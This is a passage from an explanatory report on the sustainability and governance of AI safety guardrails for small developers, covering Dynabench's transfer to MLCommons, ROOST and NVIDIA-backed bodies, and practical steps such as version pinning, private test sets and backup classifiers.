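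The uncertainty requirement is the furthest from current practice. If six people in ten consider a joke abusive, the score should reflect that split. Most classifiers instead return the model's confidence, which can be very high even when people disagree about the joke.

Open weights help mainly with the technical requirements and independence. Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard do no better than the closed service on accountability.

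A guardrail could meet all ten requirements and still miss too much harmful content. In their position paper, Hartmann and colleagues neither tested whether tools that meet the requirements work better nor estimated what such a tool would cost. They warn that their list reflects researchers' priorities more than practitioners'.

Some of the requirements also conflict with privacy. With the information that a shopkeeper had just gone bankrupt, the guardrail might detect a desperate message that looks harmless by itself. But the bookkeeping company would have to include the shopkeeper's financial troubles in every check, possibly sending them to another company's server.

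### The transfer of Dynabench

Companies can hand over a project instead of closing it. Meta did this in 2022 with Dynabench, a platform where people write test questions designed to defeat current AI models. It handed the platform to MLCommons, the consortium whose hazard list Llama Guard uses. Hartmann and colleagues call this transfer "the migration PERSPECTIVE API never made".

MLCommons is a non-profit whose working group on AI risk includes people from industry, universities and civil society. It already maintains a public safety benchmark, AILuminate, in numbered versions. Hartmann and colleagues want three academic associations to set up a permanent body with its own funding that could take over retired tools and maintain them in the same way. They also suggest that Jigsaw could pass Perspective to a group that can maintain it.

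Dynabench is only a partial precedent for transferring Perspective to a non-profit. Dynabench collects test questions, while Perspective is a live service that handles an enormous number of requests. A non-profit that inherited Perspective would have needed far more computing power, or would have had to publish the weights and let users run the model themselves. Publishing the weights seems realistic, since a forum with a few thousand posts a day doesn't need Google's capacity. Dynabench's transfer shows that a company can hand over a project, but not that the new owner will keep it well funded.

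### The companies behind the shared bodies

These bodies rely heavily on the companies that small developers already depend on. Google and OpenAI are founding partners of ROOST, and OpenAI trained the best-known model that ROOST promotes. ROOST's first board chair, Clint Smith, was also Discord's chief legal officer. NVIDIA founded the Alliance, publishes guardrail models and sells the graphics cards that run them. If these companies stopped supporting these bodies, small developers could lose access to safety tools, as Smyte's customers did in 2018 when Twitter bought Smyte and shut off its service.

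ROOST says that gpt-oss-safeguard is a permanent shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back", and that each organisation applies its own policy instead of OpenAI's. François also points to a Technical Design Committee, through which engineers from across the field guide ROOST's decisions. The Linux Foundation describes itself as a neutral home where competitors can work on infrastructure they all need.

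ROOST is right that OpenAI can't withdraw the model, because the Apache licence is permanent. But if OpenAI lost interest, the bookkeeping company might never get a better version. ROOST could legally train the model further, but OpenAI has not released the training data, and ROOST's budget of about $7 million a year also has to cover Coop and Osprey.

ROOST offers more protection with those two tools because it develops the code itself and can continue without Discord or Cove. It still needs money, however, and its first four years of funding run out in early 2029. Because ROOST has not published each donor's share, outsiders cannot judge whether it could survive losing its largest donor.

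These bodies could also be reluctant to criticise their donors, but the head of at least one has done so. François, who runs ROOST, was one of five people whose article drew attention to the racial gap in OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse material, although OpenAI funds ROOST. One article doesn't prove that ROOST is independent, but an organisation under OpenAI's control would probably have kept quiet.

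The Linux Foundation's answer is harder to assess because neutrality depends on who can vote, who can change the rules and whether NVIDIA has a special role. A public charter would settle these questions. The Alliance also wants to influence policy. In its launch announcement, NVIDIA warns regulators that blanket restrictions on open AI systems would weaken defenders. The warning may be correct, but NVIDIA has a commercial interest in making it, since it sells more GPUs when more companies run their own models.

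For most small developers, the realistic alternative to a tool from ROOST is a service from a single company. Although the objection justifies asking ROOST and the Alliance to publish their accounts and voting rules, it is therefore a weak reason to avoid their software.

### What a small developer can do alone

A company of five can also take the following steps to protect itself without waiting for anyone else. There is evidence that the problems these steps address are real, but no published trial appears to compare companies that took them with companies that did not.

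The most direct evidence supports version pinning. When Jigsaw retrained Perspective, many scores changed sharply, and users could not stay on the old version.

EleutherAI, a research group, maintains a widely used program for testing language models. Each test has a version number, which contributors raise whenever they make a change that affects results, and they record the date and the reason. The bookkeepers could also track their policy and threshold versions this way in a simple text file, with entries such as "version 4, 12 March: added forged receipts after two misses".

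The evidence for using a private test set is strong but indirect. When Mozilla.ai ran gpt-oss-safeguard on two public test sets that measure false alarms, the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 44 per cent of those in OR-Bench. The bookkeepers cannot tell from either figure how often the model would flag a question about VAT.

The test set should stay private because publishers may train their models on public test sets, deliberately or by accident. Mozilla.ai's results include a "Contam." column, presumably for this kind of contamination, but it is empty for every test.

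The company could start with 50 harmful messages instead of the 250 discussed earlier. With these, it could measure a recall of about 80 per cent to within 11 percentage points. If 2 per cent of its messages are harmful, somebody would have to read about 2,500 to find 50, which would take about 21 hours at 30 seconds each. The other 2,450 messages would be enough to measure a false positive rate of 5 per cent to within about one point. The company couldn't use a set of this size to tell which of two good guardrails is better, but it could detect that a new version had stopped catching half of the harmful messages.

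The evidence for keeping a second guardrail ready is that providers have withdrawn guardrails a few times, including twice at Groq. A company with a tested replacement could have switched in an afternoon. The evidence for running two guardrails on every message is weaker, because little is known about how often both miss the same harmful content.

The backup guardrail should come from a different publisher than the main one and have downloadable weights, so that no single company can withdraw both. If the bookkeepers use OpenAI's free service every day, they could keep a copy of Shieldstral as the backup, with its own policy and a threshold chosen on their test set. Twice a year, they could run the test set through both, then disconnect the main guardrail in a test version of the chatbot and check that the backup takes over.
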